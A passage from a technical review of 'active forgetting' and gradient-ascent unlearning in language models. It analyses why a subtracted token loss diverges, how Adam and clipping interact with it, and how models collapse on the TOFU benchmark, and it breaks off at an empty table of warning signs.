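Even the lower figure is 1.2 points above ignoring at the same ρ. This is surprising because, with λ = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.7, a negative token has about 1/4,300 of the weight of a positive one, so the penalty should leave the model almost unchanged. Perhaps the program scales the penalty differently from the published formula. If not, scores can differ by more than a point for reasons unrelated to the penalty, and the reported spread between runs understates the uncertainty. In that case, there would probably still be an advantage, but its size would be less certain than the reported 3.79 points suggests.

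The best constant λ is also oddly small compared with the values in the best schedule. With 50,000 examples and 24 per step, a run lasts about 2,100 steps, and the rising λ passes the best constant, 0.0001, on the first step. Its average over the run is 0.125, more than a thousand times the best constant. The two findings are compatible if a strong penalty does harm mainly at the start, before the model has learned much from the positive tokens.

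Taheri and colleagues also varied t_min and t_max. We can learn little about the method from stable results across values of t_min, because t_min barely affects λ. With t_max at 0.25, raising t_min tenfold from 0.00001 to 0.0001 changes the final λ from 0.24999 to 0.2499. In the formula as printed, λ starts at zero rather than at t_min. In practice, only t_max controls the strength of the penalty, and Taheri and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the settings.

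### Why might penalising beat ignoring?

The reasoning behind SIGUA doesn't directly apply here. SIGUA helped most when a network had already memorised false labels, but Taheri and colleagues train for a single epoch, so the model can't have already memorised a training example earlier in the run. If the penalty helps, it must weaken tendencies the model learned in earlier training or from similar examples during the run.

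A theoretical appendix in one version of the paper gives an upper limit on the model's expected loss on the target task, but it does not explain the advantage of forgetting over ignoring. In the derivation, the negative tokens get no gradient, which describes ignoring rather than forgetting. The proof also assumes that the token loss never exceeds a fixed number, although the loss has no upper limit. Taheri and colleagues remark that one term of the limit can become negative when the forgotten tokens are truly harmful, which would improve the guarantee. But that term is a sum of absolute values multiplied by positive constants, so it cannot be negative.

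The appendix also includes an argument for increasing λ linearly, which is that this minimises the total distance of λ from its starting value. The argument is wrong, because keeping λ at its starting value until the last step would give a smaller total. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

Some later methods get good results without a penalty. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that left out of the loss those tokens to which the model gave a low probability while being confident of another token. This nearly eliminated the decline in general ability that standard SFT caused on the benchmarks used. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) also gives noisy tokens a weight of zero. If a model already gives "Canberra" a high probability as the capital, the main danger is that training on "Sydney" will lower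 that probability, and ignoring the token is enough to prevent this. A penalty is more useful when the model already gives the wrong token a substantial probability.

### Forgetting one subject to learn another

In *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) also subtract a loss during fine-tuning, but on text from outside the fine-tuning data. They propose that some of what a model learned earlier gets in the way of a new task. To help a model learn arithmetic, for instance, they make it forget some of its answers about dentistry. These answers need not be wrong, so this tests active forgetting without noisy tokens.

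The pretraining data are usually unavailable, so Jiang and colleagues let the model write the text to be forgotten. They give it questions from the other subject and collect its answers. They then estimate which answers conflict most with the new task:

1. Fine-tune the model on the new task in the ordinary way and note where its parameters end up.
2. Compute where a single training step on one of the collected answers would take the original parameters.
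3. Measure the squared distance between the two positions, giving more weight to parameters that matter more for the new task. The weights come from the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter.

The method selects the answers with the largest distances to forget, then restarts training from the original model. For every seven examples of the new task, it subtracts 0.05 or 0.1 times the loss on one of these answers. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.007 or 0.014 in the combined objective, around a tenth or less of the average λ that Taheri and colleagues used.

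Jiang and colleagues tried this on five subjects: arithmetic (the GSM8K test), elementary science (QASC), sentiment in film reviews, dentistry and psychology. In the most reliable variant, the model learned one subject while forgetting answers from the other four. With a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy rose on every subject, and the average rose from 39.1% to 40.9%. The average gain was about 2 points in an 8-billion-parameter model and about half a point in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. These gains are smaller than those of Taheri and colleagues, and the tables don't show how much results varied between runs. When the model forgot only one other subject, it sometimes did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, especially when learning dentistry.

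Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of answers matters by penalising those with the smallest distances instead. On average this helped less, and the results varied more, with some severe drops in accuracy. But penalising these supposedly harmless answers did not always hurt, so the researchers treat their distance measure as a rule of thumb.

The timing of the penalties made a larger difference. When Jiang and colleagues did all the forgetting before the learning, with the same number of penalised answers, accuracy on the science questions fell from 43% to about 11%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options. They think the early penalties destroyed basic knowledge that the later training could not restore. Placing the penalties at random points during training did less damage, but the science score was still only about 39%, compared with 45% when they came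 at regular intervals. Random placement sometimes puts several penalties close together, which could explain the lower score. Single results may also vary a good deal from run to run, since random placement scored higher than regular intervals in psychology.

Results outside this setting were mixed. Translation scores improved by at most half a percent of their original value. On arithmetic problems posed in five languages, forgetting a mixture of the other languages helped every time, but forgetting a single language often hurt when neither it nor the language being learned was English. A model learning to solve problems in Italian lost 35% of its already low accuracy when it was also trained to forget Spanish.

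Even at these low weights, the penalty removed nearly all of the model's accuracy on the forgotten subject in about half of the combinations. Part of this loss occurred because the model stopped answering in the right format. After learning arithmetic while forgetting multiple-choice science questions, the model could still reason sensibly about a film review and conclude that it was negative, but it ended with a sum instead of choosing one of the lettered options. Accuracy also fell on subjects that were neither learned nor forgotten. When the model learned elementary science and forgot psychology, its average accuracy on film reviews and dentistry was 17% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

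## Why can a subtracted loss grow without limit?

Jiang and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty did serious damage even at very low weights. A small weight gives limited protection because the gradient from a subtracted loss does not weaken as the model forgets. In many cases the objective also has no minimum where training could settle.

### The push on each logit

At one position in the text, let z_k be the logit of each possible next token k and p_k its probability, and let a be the penalised token. By the definition of the softmax,

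log p_a = z_a − log(sum of e^z over all tokens).

Training minimises λ × log p_a, so we need the slope of log p_a with respect to each logit. Raising z_a by a tiny amount raises the first term by that amount and the second by p_a times that amount. Raising another logit z_k leaves the first term alone and raises the second by p_k times the amount. The slopes are therefore

1 − p_a for the penalised token, and −p_k for every other token k.

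Gradient descent moves each logit against its slope, so one step with learning rate η (eta) lowers z_a by ηλ(1 − p_a) and raises every other z_k by ηλp_k. *SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing personal details from models that handle both images and text, derives the same gradient.

Ordinary training uses these formulas with the signs reversed, so its push shrinks towards zero as the model learns a token. Under the subtracted loss, the push grows as the model forgets the token, levelling off at 1. The downward push on "Sydney" is 0.80 when its probability is 0.20, 0.98 at 0.02, and 0.9999 at 0.0001. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* gives this behaviour as a reason for leaving plain gradient ascent out of a comparison of 14 unlearning methods.

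Once the penalised token is almost impossible, further steps mainly change the probabilities of other tokens. Suppose "Sydney" has become negligible and the model gives "Canberra" 0.70, "Melbourne" 0.20 and "Perth" 0.10. A step with ηλ = 0.1 raises their logits by 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01. The new probabilities are 0.711, 0.193 and 0.096, so "Melbourne" and "Perth" have become less likely even though the loss doesn't penalise them. *SPS* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for language models, calls this a squeezing effect. Penalising a token of negligible probability barely changes its own probability but lowers the probabilities of nearly all other tokens. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect is stronger when the penalised token is already less likely. Like the penalty itself, the squeezing effect helps only if the model already prefers the right answer.

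### When does the objective have a minimum?

In active forgetting, the positive tokens can hold the penalty back. We can work out exactly when they succeed in a simple case. Suppose one context, meaning one exact stretch of preceding text, occurs many times in the data, and the model can set the probabilities after it freely. For each token k, add up the weights of its positive occurrences, subtract λ times the weights of its negative occurrences, and call the result c_k. The objective for this context is

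objective = −Σ c_k × log p_k.

Suppose first that no c_k is negative and at least one is positive. Let C be the sum of all the c_k. The best probabilities are then p_k = c_k / C. To see why, write q_k for c_k / C. The difference between the objective at any probabilities p and the objective at q is

C × Σ q_k × log(q_k / p_k).

The sum is the KL divergence between q and p, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when p and q are the same, so no other choice of p does better than q.

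If some c_k is negative, the objective has no minimum, however large the positive weights of the other tokens are. As p_k falls towards zero and the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion to what they already have, −c_k × log p_k falls without limit while the other terms stay finite.

Suppose token A follows the context eight times, always as a positive token, and token B follows it once as a positive token and three times as a negative one. Then c_A = 8 and c_B = 1 − 3λ.

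| λ | c_B | Best probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.030 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 1/3 | 0 | approaches 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | no minimum |

With λ = 0.25, the penalty lowers B's probability from 11% to 3% and then stops lowering it, as a developer would want. When λ is above 1/3, the penalty keeps lowering B's probability indefinitely.

The slope of the whole objective with respect to z_k is C × p_k − c_k. Below the limit of λ = 1/3, the slope for B's logit reaches zero at the probability in the table. At exactly 1/3, B's logit keeps falling, but more and more slowly. Above 1/3, the slope never drops below 3λ − 1, so the logit keeps falling at a steady rate. That rate is 0.02 per unit of learning rate when λ is 0.34 and 0.5 when λ is 0.5. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.34 therefore makes the divergence 25 times slower but does not prevent it.

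For a token that is only ever negative, c_k is below zero at any λ above zero, so no choice of λ gives a minimum. This is the usual case in active forgetting, because a long stretch of text seldom occurs twice. Most negative tokens therefore appear only once in their exact context, with no positive occurrence to offset the penalty. Repeated contexts would not help, because the score that Taheri and colleagues use depends only on the token and the text before it, and every repetition would get the same score and the same mark. If a model could set its probabilities separately for each context, their objective would have no minimum.

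Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about whole responses in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. They consider reinforcement learning on a fixed set of responses, with a reward of +1 for good ones and −1 for bad ones, so training raises the log-probability of the good responses and lowers that of the bad ones. The objective improves without limit as the probability of even one bad response approaches zero. They add that any fixed minimum weight on the bad responses, however small, must eventually ruin the model. Removing the bad responses from the data bounds the objective again, which is why ignoring noisy tokens is safe in this respect.

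Real networks can't set their predictions for each context separately, because all contexts share the same parameters. This sharing can help limit how far the subtracted loss grows. Lowering the probability of "Sydney" after one question also tends to lower it after similar questions, where positive tokens counteract the drop, much as B's one positive occurrence does in the example. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* describes how a retain loss can hold a model at a stationary point. Sharing helps more when the contexts overlap more inside the network, so it probably helps less in a large model that distinguishes them well.

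*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact solution for a case with shared parameters. It uses a simple two-class model in which each group of related examples depends on its own weight. The loss includes a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights by adding a term that grows with their square. In the solution, a group's weight depends on its share of the data to keep minus its share of the data to forget. This difference plays the role of c_k. If it is negative and the ridge penalty is weak, the formula has no solution. However, the paper uses an exponential loss to simplify the mathematics, which overstates the danger. The token loss grows only in proportion to the logits, so a squared penalty would eventually overtake it.

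Even when a minimum exists, training may not stay there, because each step uses a small random batch and the resulting noise can build up. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyses small movements around an optimum when descent on some data alternates with ascent on other data. If the interaction between the two sets is strong enough relative to stabilising factors such as the batch size, the ascent steps outweigh the descent steps and the model leaves the optimum. The paper also shows that this condition is close to exact.

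### How fast do the logits diverge?

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a one-layer classifier to explain how fast the weights diverge. Each class has its own weights, and its logit is the weighted sum of the inputs. Once the penalised class has a probability near zero, the gradient for its weights is almost equal to the input, however much the model has already forgotten. Each step therefore moves the weights by about the same amount, and the total distance grows in proportion to the number of steps.

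This is very different from ordinary training. In this example, a context has two equally likely tokens, and training changes the logits directly with a learning rate of 0.1. The table compares the gap that each kind of training opens between the tokens.

| Steps | Gap after ordinary training on one token | Gap after penalising one token |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 5,000 | 6.9 | 999 |

Training for ten times as many steps barely widens the first gap, because the push has nearly vanished, but it makes the second gap ten times as large.

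Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem about logistic regression, the standard model for two classes, trained by plain gradient descent on the subtracted loss alone, with no positive examples. After t steps, the distance that the logits of the forgotten examples have moved lies between two fixed multiples of the learning rate times t. The theorem assumes that the model has at least as many parameters as there are examples to forget, that the starting weights and the inputs are limited in size, and that the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another.

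The proof assumes that the inputs are nearly at right angles, so the other examples can cancel at most half of the push on any one example. That push never weakens, so each step moves the example's logit by at least a fixed amount. The assumption is strict, because the permitted overlap shrinks as the number of examples grows, and contexts in real text overlap a great deal. But overlap does not necessarily slow the divergence, because the pushes add up if training penalises the same common word in many similar contexts.

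Zhang and colleagues suspect that some divergence is unavoidable in unlearning, because unlearning aims to undo earlier training. They object mainly to how fast the divergence grows, and their proposed loss slows that growth from linear to logarithmic.

### What happens to the weights of a deep network?

*Stable Forgetting* extends the argument to networks with many layers. Its theorems cover simple feedforward networks, which lack the attention layers that let a language model combine information from different tokens. They also assume pure ascent and a loss that tends to infinity, so they describe the consequences of divergence but do not prove that it will occur.

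Let m be the largest competing logit minus the penalised token's logit. The token's loss is at least m and at most log(1 + n × e^m), where n is the number of possible tokens. The loss can therefore grow without limit only if m does, which requires the penalised token's logit to fall without limit or another logit to rise without limit.

The second result concerns the last layer, which computes the logits by multiplying its weights by the activations from the layer before. If the activations stay bounded, the logits can grow without limit only if the weights do, so the last layer's weights tend to infinity. If the activations do not stay bounded, the layer's gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps, because each is the product of the activations and the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which doesn't shrink toward zero.

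A third theorem extends the problem to earlier layers. The gradient for an early layer passes through the weights of all the later ones, so huge weights at the end can produce huge gradients at the beginning. The theorem requires that activations are bounded, that the intermediate layers do not cancel the signal, and that the push on the logits keeps a fixed share of its strength in the direction the last layer amplifies most. The printed proof needs a slightly stronger assumption about the intermediate layers. It assumes that they pass on some signal at every step, but that amount could shrink towards zero, which could offset the growing weights.

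In some fine-tuning setups, the token loss does have a limit. Many current models rescale the activations to a fixed size just before the output layer, and developers who use LoRA often leave the output layer frozen. In such a model, neither the last activations nor the last weights can grow, so the logits and the token loss are bounded. This bound is unlikely to protect the model, because a gap of only 50 between two logits already makes one token about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as the other.

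Measurements in *Stable Forgetting* suggest that the growth is a practical problem even with a retain loss. Its experiments used LoRA to make a small language model, Phi-1.5, forget a tenth of a set of invented author biographies. The size of the gradients reached about 100,000 within 1,000 steps, but stayed between about 10 and 100 in a variant that passed the LoRA matrices through a sine function to keep their values bounded. The feedforward layers grew far more than the attention layers, which supports the decision to analyse them first. The theorems do not cover training with a retain loss, so these measurements are evidence separate from the proofs.

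Growth in a deep network can also be faster than linear. If a logit is the product of two weights, the gradient with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight. Under plain gradient descent, both weights grow exponentially if the gradient on the logit stays constant. A LoRA update is also a product of two matrices, although the optimiser used in practice may limit how fast they grow.

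### Why do clipping and Adam help only partly?

Gradient clipping, a standard defence against exploding gradients, scales the gradient down to a chosen limit whenever its overall size exceeds that limit. This prevents one large step from ruining the model, but it does not limit the sum of many steps. The penalty's steps add up because they keep pushing the same logits in the same direction, whereas random errors in successive gradients partly cancel out.

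Gradient clipping also doesn't restore the balance between learning and forgetting, because it shrinks both parts of the gradient by the same factor. Suppose the penalty's gradient has grown to a size of 100 while the positive tokens contribute 1. Clipping the total to about 1 leaves the positive tokens with about 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing from them and each step goes mostly towards forgetting.

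The second complication is the optimiser, which for language models is usually Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, it divides the average of the recent gradients by their typical size. Multiplying the entire loss by a constant therefore barely changes the steps, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the loss consisted only of the penalty, a λ of 0.001 would train the model in nearly the same way as a λ of 1.

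When the loss also includes positive tokens, λ sets the size of the penalty relative to their gradient, which can shrink. Suppose that, for one parameter, the positive tokens contribute a gradient of 1 and the penalty contributes 0.01 in the opposite direction, so the penalty has little effect. If the model learns the positive tokens so well that their gradient drops to 0.001, the penalty is ten times as large. Adam then scales the remaining gradient up to a step of normal size, and the parameter moves in the penalty's direction almost as fast as it once moved in the opposite direction. This is probably part of why Han and colleagues considered full-strength ascent especially dangerous with Adam.

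Two things delay this reversal. By default, Adam measures the typical gradient size over roughly the last 1,000 steps, so it adjusts slowly. Text is also never fully predictable, so the gradients from positive tokens vary between batches even when the model has stopped improving on average. This variation keeps the divisor large and the penalty's share of each step small. The danger is greatest when training repeats a small data set until the model has nearly memorised its positive tokens.

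A smaller step size for the ascent part can avoid the effect of Adam's rescaling. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) sets the step size for forgetting to a fraction of the one for retained data. The program must apply this reduction after the rescaling, or Adam will largely undo it. The smaller step size only slows the divergence. If the fraction is a tenth, the logits need about ten times as many steps to move the same distance.

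Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, does in principle limit how large the weights can grow. In AdamW with a decay of 0.01, a weight pushed steadily in one direction levels off at a size of about 100, while typical weights in a language model are well below 1. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight would take on the order of ten million steps to get close to that limit. Zhang and colleagues used these settings, and gradient ascent still ruined their model.

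### Why do short runs often survive?

A loss that can fall forever does no harm if training ends early enough, because the sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly limits how far Adam can move any parameter. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and lowering it linearly to zero halves that sum compared with a constant rate. But if the rate falls in proportion to 1/step, the sum has no limit, so a long enough run would still diverge, though slowly.

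The rising λ that Taheri and colleagues used further reduces the penalty's total effect. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate that falls linearly to zero, the penalty has a third of the total effect it would have with a constant λ of 0.25.

Passing through the data only once probably also helps. Taheri and colleagues pushed directly on each negative token once, using the value of λ at that step, and any further pushes came from other negative tokens in similar contexts. Zhang and colleagues went through their forget data ten times, pushing on the same tokens in every epoch.

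But a short run and a falling learning rate are not enough on their own. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the learning rate linearly after the first epoch. When they trained the model to forget the smallest set, which covered 1% of the invented authors, forgetting was best after six steps and then got drastically worse, even when they added a retain loss. Stable training seems to depend on combining a small λ, plenty of positive tokens and few repetitions.

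Goh and colleagues had better results with a heavier penalty. They gave the subtracted loss the same weight as the retain loss and trained for four epochs with AdamW, a clipping limit of 1 and a learning rate that fell linearly after a short warm-up. Their model stayed competitive on the retained data. But they trained only small additions to one part of the attention layers, and used another loss to keep the model's internal signals on the retained data close to those of the original model. These restrictions may have contributed more to the result than the clipping or the learning-rate schedule.

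Choosing when to stop is difficult because the training objective keeps improving while the model gets worse. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried gradient ascent on image classifiers with many combinations of learning rate and run length, and most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. The model also forgets individual examples at different speeds, so one stopping point is unlikely to suit them all. Developers who use active forgetting can choose more easily because they want better performance on a task, which they can measure on held-out data during the run.

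## What happens to the rest of the model when the penalty is too strong?

If the penalty is too strong, the model loses abilities unrelated to the penalised tokens, and in the worst cases it writes only gibberish. The clearest records come from machine unlearning, where researchers track the damage as it develops.

### Collapse on the TOFU benchmark

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of 4,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote about 200 invented authors. No model can have seen information about these authors in pretraining, so researchers control everything it learns about them. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all 200 authors and then used gradient ascent to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. For comparison, they trained a model without any data on the authors to be forgotten.

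Zhang and colleagues scored the results in two ways. Model utility measures how well the model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. A value near 1 means that the test detects no difference, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

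Forgetting 5% of the authors took ten epochs, or about 60 training steps. With gradient ascent alone, utility quickly dropped to zero, while forget quality rose briefly and then fell. On real-world questions, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original model's grew rapidly, and the model began to answer in gibberish.

Forget quality fell even as the model forgot more, because gradient ascent made the true answers far less likely than they would be for a model never trained on those facts. When asked about an unfamiliar author, such a model still writes a fluent answer with a plausible name or date, and it gives the true answer some modest probability.

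Adding a retain loss did not prevent this collapse. When the model had to forget 5% or 10% of the authors, forget quality peaked below 0.05 and then fell to almost zero. Collapse is not specific to language, since Zhang and colleagues saw similar damage in a small classifier with 200 artificial examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Even at learning rates chosen to keep training stable for 2,000 steps, the classifier's predictions on the examples to keep drifted further and further from the correct ones, with or without a retain loss.

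*Stable Forgetting*'s results for a smaller model, Phi-1.5, show how suddenly the damage can appear. "Overlap" is the share of the correct answer's wording that the model reproduces in answers about the authors it should remember.

| Authors to forget | Utility, ascent alone | Utility, with retain loss | Overlap, ascent alone | Overlap, with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
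| 1% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The 1% runs barely changed the model, and it still produced the answers it was meant to forget. With ascent alone, utility fell slightly at 5% and collapsed completely at 10%. The larger set probably also meant more training steps, so we can't tell from the table whether the set's size or the extra steps caused the collapse. At 5%, the utility score didn't reflect much of the damage, since it fell by a tenth while the overlap fell by almost a third.

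### Does a retain loss prevent collapse?

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* shows how quickly gradient ascent without a retain loss ruins a model. The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already gone through another unlearning method, and trained it on one example per step. Within about ten steps, the loss on the data the model was supposed to retain was in the hundreds.

Llama 3 chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give a loss of 11.8. If the reported figure is an average per token, a loss of 100 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This is much worse than random guessing, because the model puts almost all of its probability on wrong tokens. Its utility was 0.000 and it produced only noise. The paper ran this test on a single starting model, as a counterexample rather than a serious candidate.

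The damage also seems hard to undo. After the ruined model trained on 20 of the forgotten examples, its answers to other questions about the forgotten authors had an overlap of 0.04 with the correct ones, compared with an average of 0.41 for the 14 other unlearning methods in the paper. The low score probably means that the model could no longer answer anything, although a low score on this test is normally a good sign because it suggests that the forgotten knowledge is hard to recover.

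With a retain loss, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.470 on utility, slightly above the average of 0.44 for all 14 methods. The 8-billion-parameter model, also with a retain loss, scored 0.001, and its answers about real authors and world facts overlapped with the correct ones by at most 0.09. The gap between the two utility scores exaggerates the effect of size, because every method in the larger model's utility table scored below 0.15, which suggests harsher scoring. But the next-lowest score in that table was 0.074, so the retain loss clearly failed to preserve utility in this run.

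The collapse was barely visible in the forgotten answers. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* measures how far the log-probability of the correct token falls below that of its strongest competitor, at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. The average gap was 5.42 in the collapsed model and 4.93 in a model that had never been trained on the authors. By this measure, training had gone only slightly too far, even though the rest of the model was badly damaged.

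It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable in general. Jang and colleagues' smallest model degraded the most, but they stopped each run early, so the larger models may not have reached the later stages of the damage.

### Growth in the weights

*Stable Forgetting* also measured how much the weights of Phi-1.5 grew, despite a retain loss, in the LoRA runs described earlier. The feedforward components grew to 280 times their initial size over 1,000 steps, and the deeper layers were the most unstable. The logits also drifted widely. In the bounded variant, the updates levelled off after about 300 steps and the logits stayed near zero.

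LoRA updates normally start at zero, so some growth is inevitable. The comparison with the bounded variant is therefore more informative than the figure of 280. Both variants trained on the same data, but only the unbounded variant's update kept growing.

The unbounded variant's utility fell by almost half, from 0.52 to 0.28. The overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.92 to 0.45 for authors the model was meant to remember, but only from 0.93 to 0.85 for authors it was meant to forget. If these figures are right, training did much more harm to the knowledge it was supposed to protect than to the knowledge it was supposed to remove. The figures should be treated with some caution because the paper contradicts itself elsewhere. For a 70-billion-parameter model, its text gives forget qualities of 0.85 to 0.92, but its table gives 0.42 to 0.48.

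### Where does the lost probability go?

Part of the damage to other tokens follows from the softmax. Suppose a model gives tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training penalises D with a step of size 1 on the logits. The step raises the logits of A, B and C by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09, and lowers that of D by 0.99. The table shows the probabilities after one such step and after further ones.

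| Steps | A | B | C | D (penalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.864 | 0.116 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.971 | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.000002 |

Like "Melbourne" and "Perth" in the earlier example, B and C lose probability because the logit of the most likely token, A, rises more than theirs. In the first step, A's probability rises by 0.083. Less than a tenth of that comes from D, whose probability was already very low, and the rest comes from B and C.

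If training penalises A instead, one step changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D to 0.439, 0.442, 0.108 and 0.011. B, C and D all gain, and B becomes the most likely token. Penalising a likely token moves a lot of probability to the other tokens.

For small steps, a simple rule separates the winners from the losers. If the penalised token has probability p, another token gains when its own probability is above

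(sum of the squared probabilities of all the other tokens) − p × (1 − p),

where "other" means every token except the penalised one. With D penalised, the limit is 0.458 − 0.010 = 0.448, so only A gains. With A penalised, the limit is negative, so everything else gains. The likeliest of the other tokens always gains, because the sum of the squares can't exceed the largest probability in it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* states this as a guarantee.

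Ren and Sutherland (2024) named the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, which studies how a training step on one example changes a model's predictions on others. They applied it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Researchers had noticed that if DPO runs for too long on a fixed set of pairs, even the preferred answers become less likely. The squeezing effect would explain this, because probability moves to whatever output is currently most likely, which may be neither answer in the pair.

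*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, also traces the problem to rejected answers that were already improbable. DPO reduces its gradient as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, but the paper argues that the push against the rejected answer often remains too large. The subtracted loss has no such reduction, so it should squeeze harder than DPO.

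In 2026, *SPS* extended the argument from single tokens to whole answers and reached the same conclusion. The derivation assumes each possible answer has its own logit. Answers in a real model share tokens and parameters, so the conclusion is only approximate.

The squeezing effect puts too much probability on the model's most likely token, which doesn't by itself produce gibberish. But an update that raises a token's probability in one context can also raise it in others, and a token that became the most likely in every context would repeat throughout the output. *Unlearners Can Lie* reports that methods based on gradient ascent, including some with a bounded loss, tend to produce strings of repeated symbols. The squeezing effect is a plausible but unproven cause of this repetition.

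### When the right answer falls too

So far, we have assumed that each logit can move separately. In a real model, each token has a fixed-length list of numbers called its unembedding, and the model represents the preceding text with another list of the same length, called the hidden embedding. The model computes the token's logit by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A training step that changes the hidden embedding therefore moves the logits of tokens with similar unembeddings together.

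Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed how much this can matter. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one token as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in each run, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

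| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

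In all these cases DPO was reducing its loss, because the rejected token fell even further than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues call the preferred answer's fall "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the probability goes to answers with the same meaning, as when "Yes" gives way to "yes" in Llama, and catastrophic if training a model to say "No" makes it say "Yes". Earlier explanations had blamed limited model capacity or interference between many training examples, but the fall occurred even in training on a single prompt with one-token answers, where such interference is impossible.

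Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the unembeddings are (−1, 0.2) for "No", (−1.5, 0) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" unembedding minus the "Never" unembedding, which is (0.5, 0.2). A step of that size lowers the logit of "No" by 0.46 and the logit of "Never" by 0.75, but raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.50. "No" gains 0.29 relative to "Never", but "Yes" gains on both. The more alike the preferred and rejected answers are, the less the difference between their unembeddings points towards the preferred one.

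The problem also appeared on a larger scale when Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had very similar hidden embeddings prevented this, and worked better than adding an ordinary loss on the preferred answers. That result is a concern for active forgetting, whose main protection is an ordinary loss on good tokens.

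The same geometry could affect the penalty on "Sydney" in the earlier example. "Canberra" is also an Australian city, so its unembedding is probably closer to that of "Sydney" than most are. A step that lowers "Sydney" may therefore lower "Canberra" too, unless "Canberra" is already likely enough for its own upward push to outweigh this effect. Wrong tokens are often similar to the right ones, because a plausible error is usually a name, date or number of the right kind.

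### How much of this applies to active forgetting?

The unlearning experiments apply a heavier and more repetitive penalty than Taheri and colleagues did. Any retain loss they use is computed on other text, whereas active forgetting trains on the positive tokens in the same responses. Training the model to predict the words before and after "Sydney" strongly pushes it to keep its grammar.

However, the penalty in active forgetting covers a lot of text. Forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors means processing 200 short answers ten times, or 2,000 answers in total. With 50,000 training examples and 30% of the tokens marked negative, active forgetting penalises roughly as many tokens as 15,000 complete responses contain. These tokens are scattered over many contexts, so some of their effects on the shared parameters should cancel out, but errors of the same kind could add up.

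Active forgetting may also start closer to the range where squeezing is strong. In TOFU, the model has memorised the answers, so the penalised tokens start out likely and at first release a lot of probability to other tokens. Noisy tokens in fine-tuning data are often unlikely from the start. In the Australian example, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.20, "Canberra" has 0.60, and the rest is spread over many tokens. When "Sydney" is penalised, only tokens with a probability above about 0.20 gain. A small step therefore makes "Canberra" more likely and every other token less likely, which is harmless only because "Canberra" is the correct answer.

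The fine-tuning results suggest that the damage is milder than on TOFU but can still become severe, as when Jiang and colleagues did all the forgetting before the learning, or when Taheri and colleagues penalised most of the tokens. The dramatic TOFU figures are therefore a poor guide to a short run with a small λ, but they show what a developer risks by raising λ, repeating the data or marking too many tokens as negative.

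### Warning signs during training

Since the training objective keeps improving during a collapse, developers have to watch other quantities:

| Quantity | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
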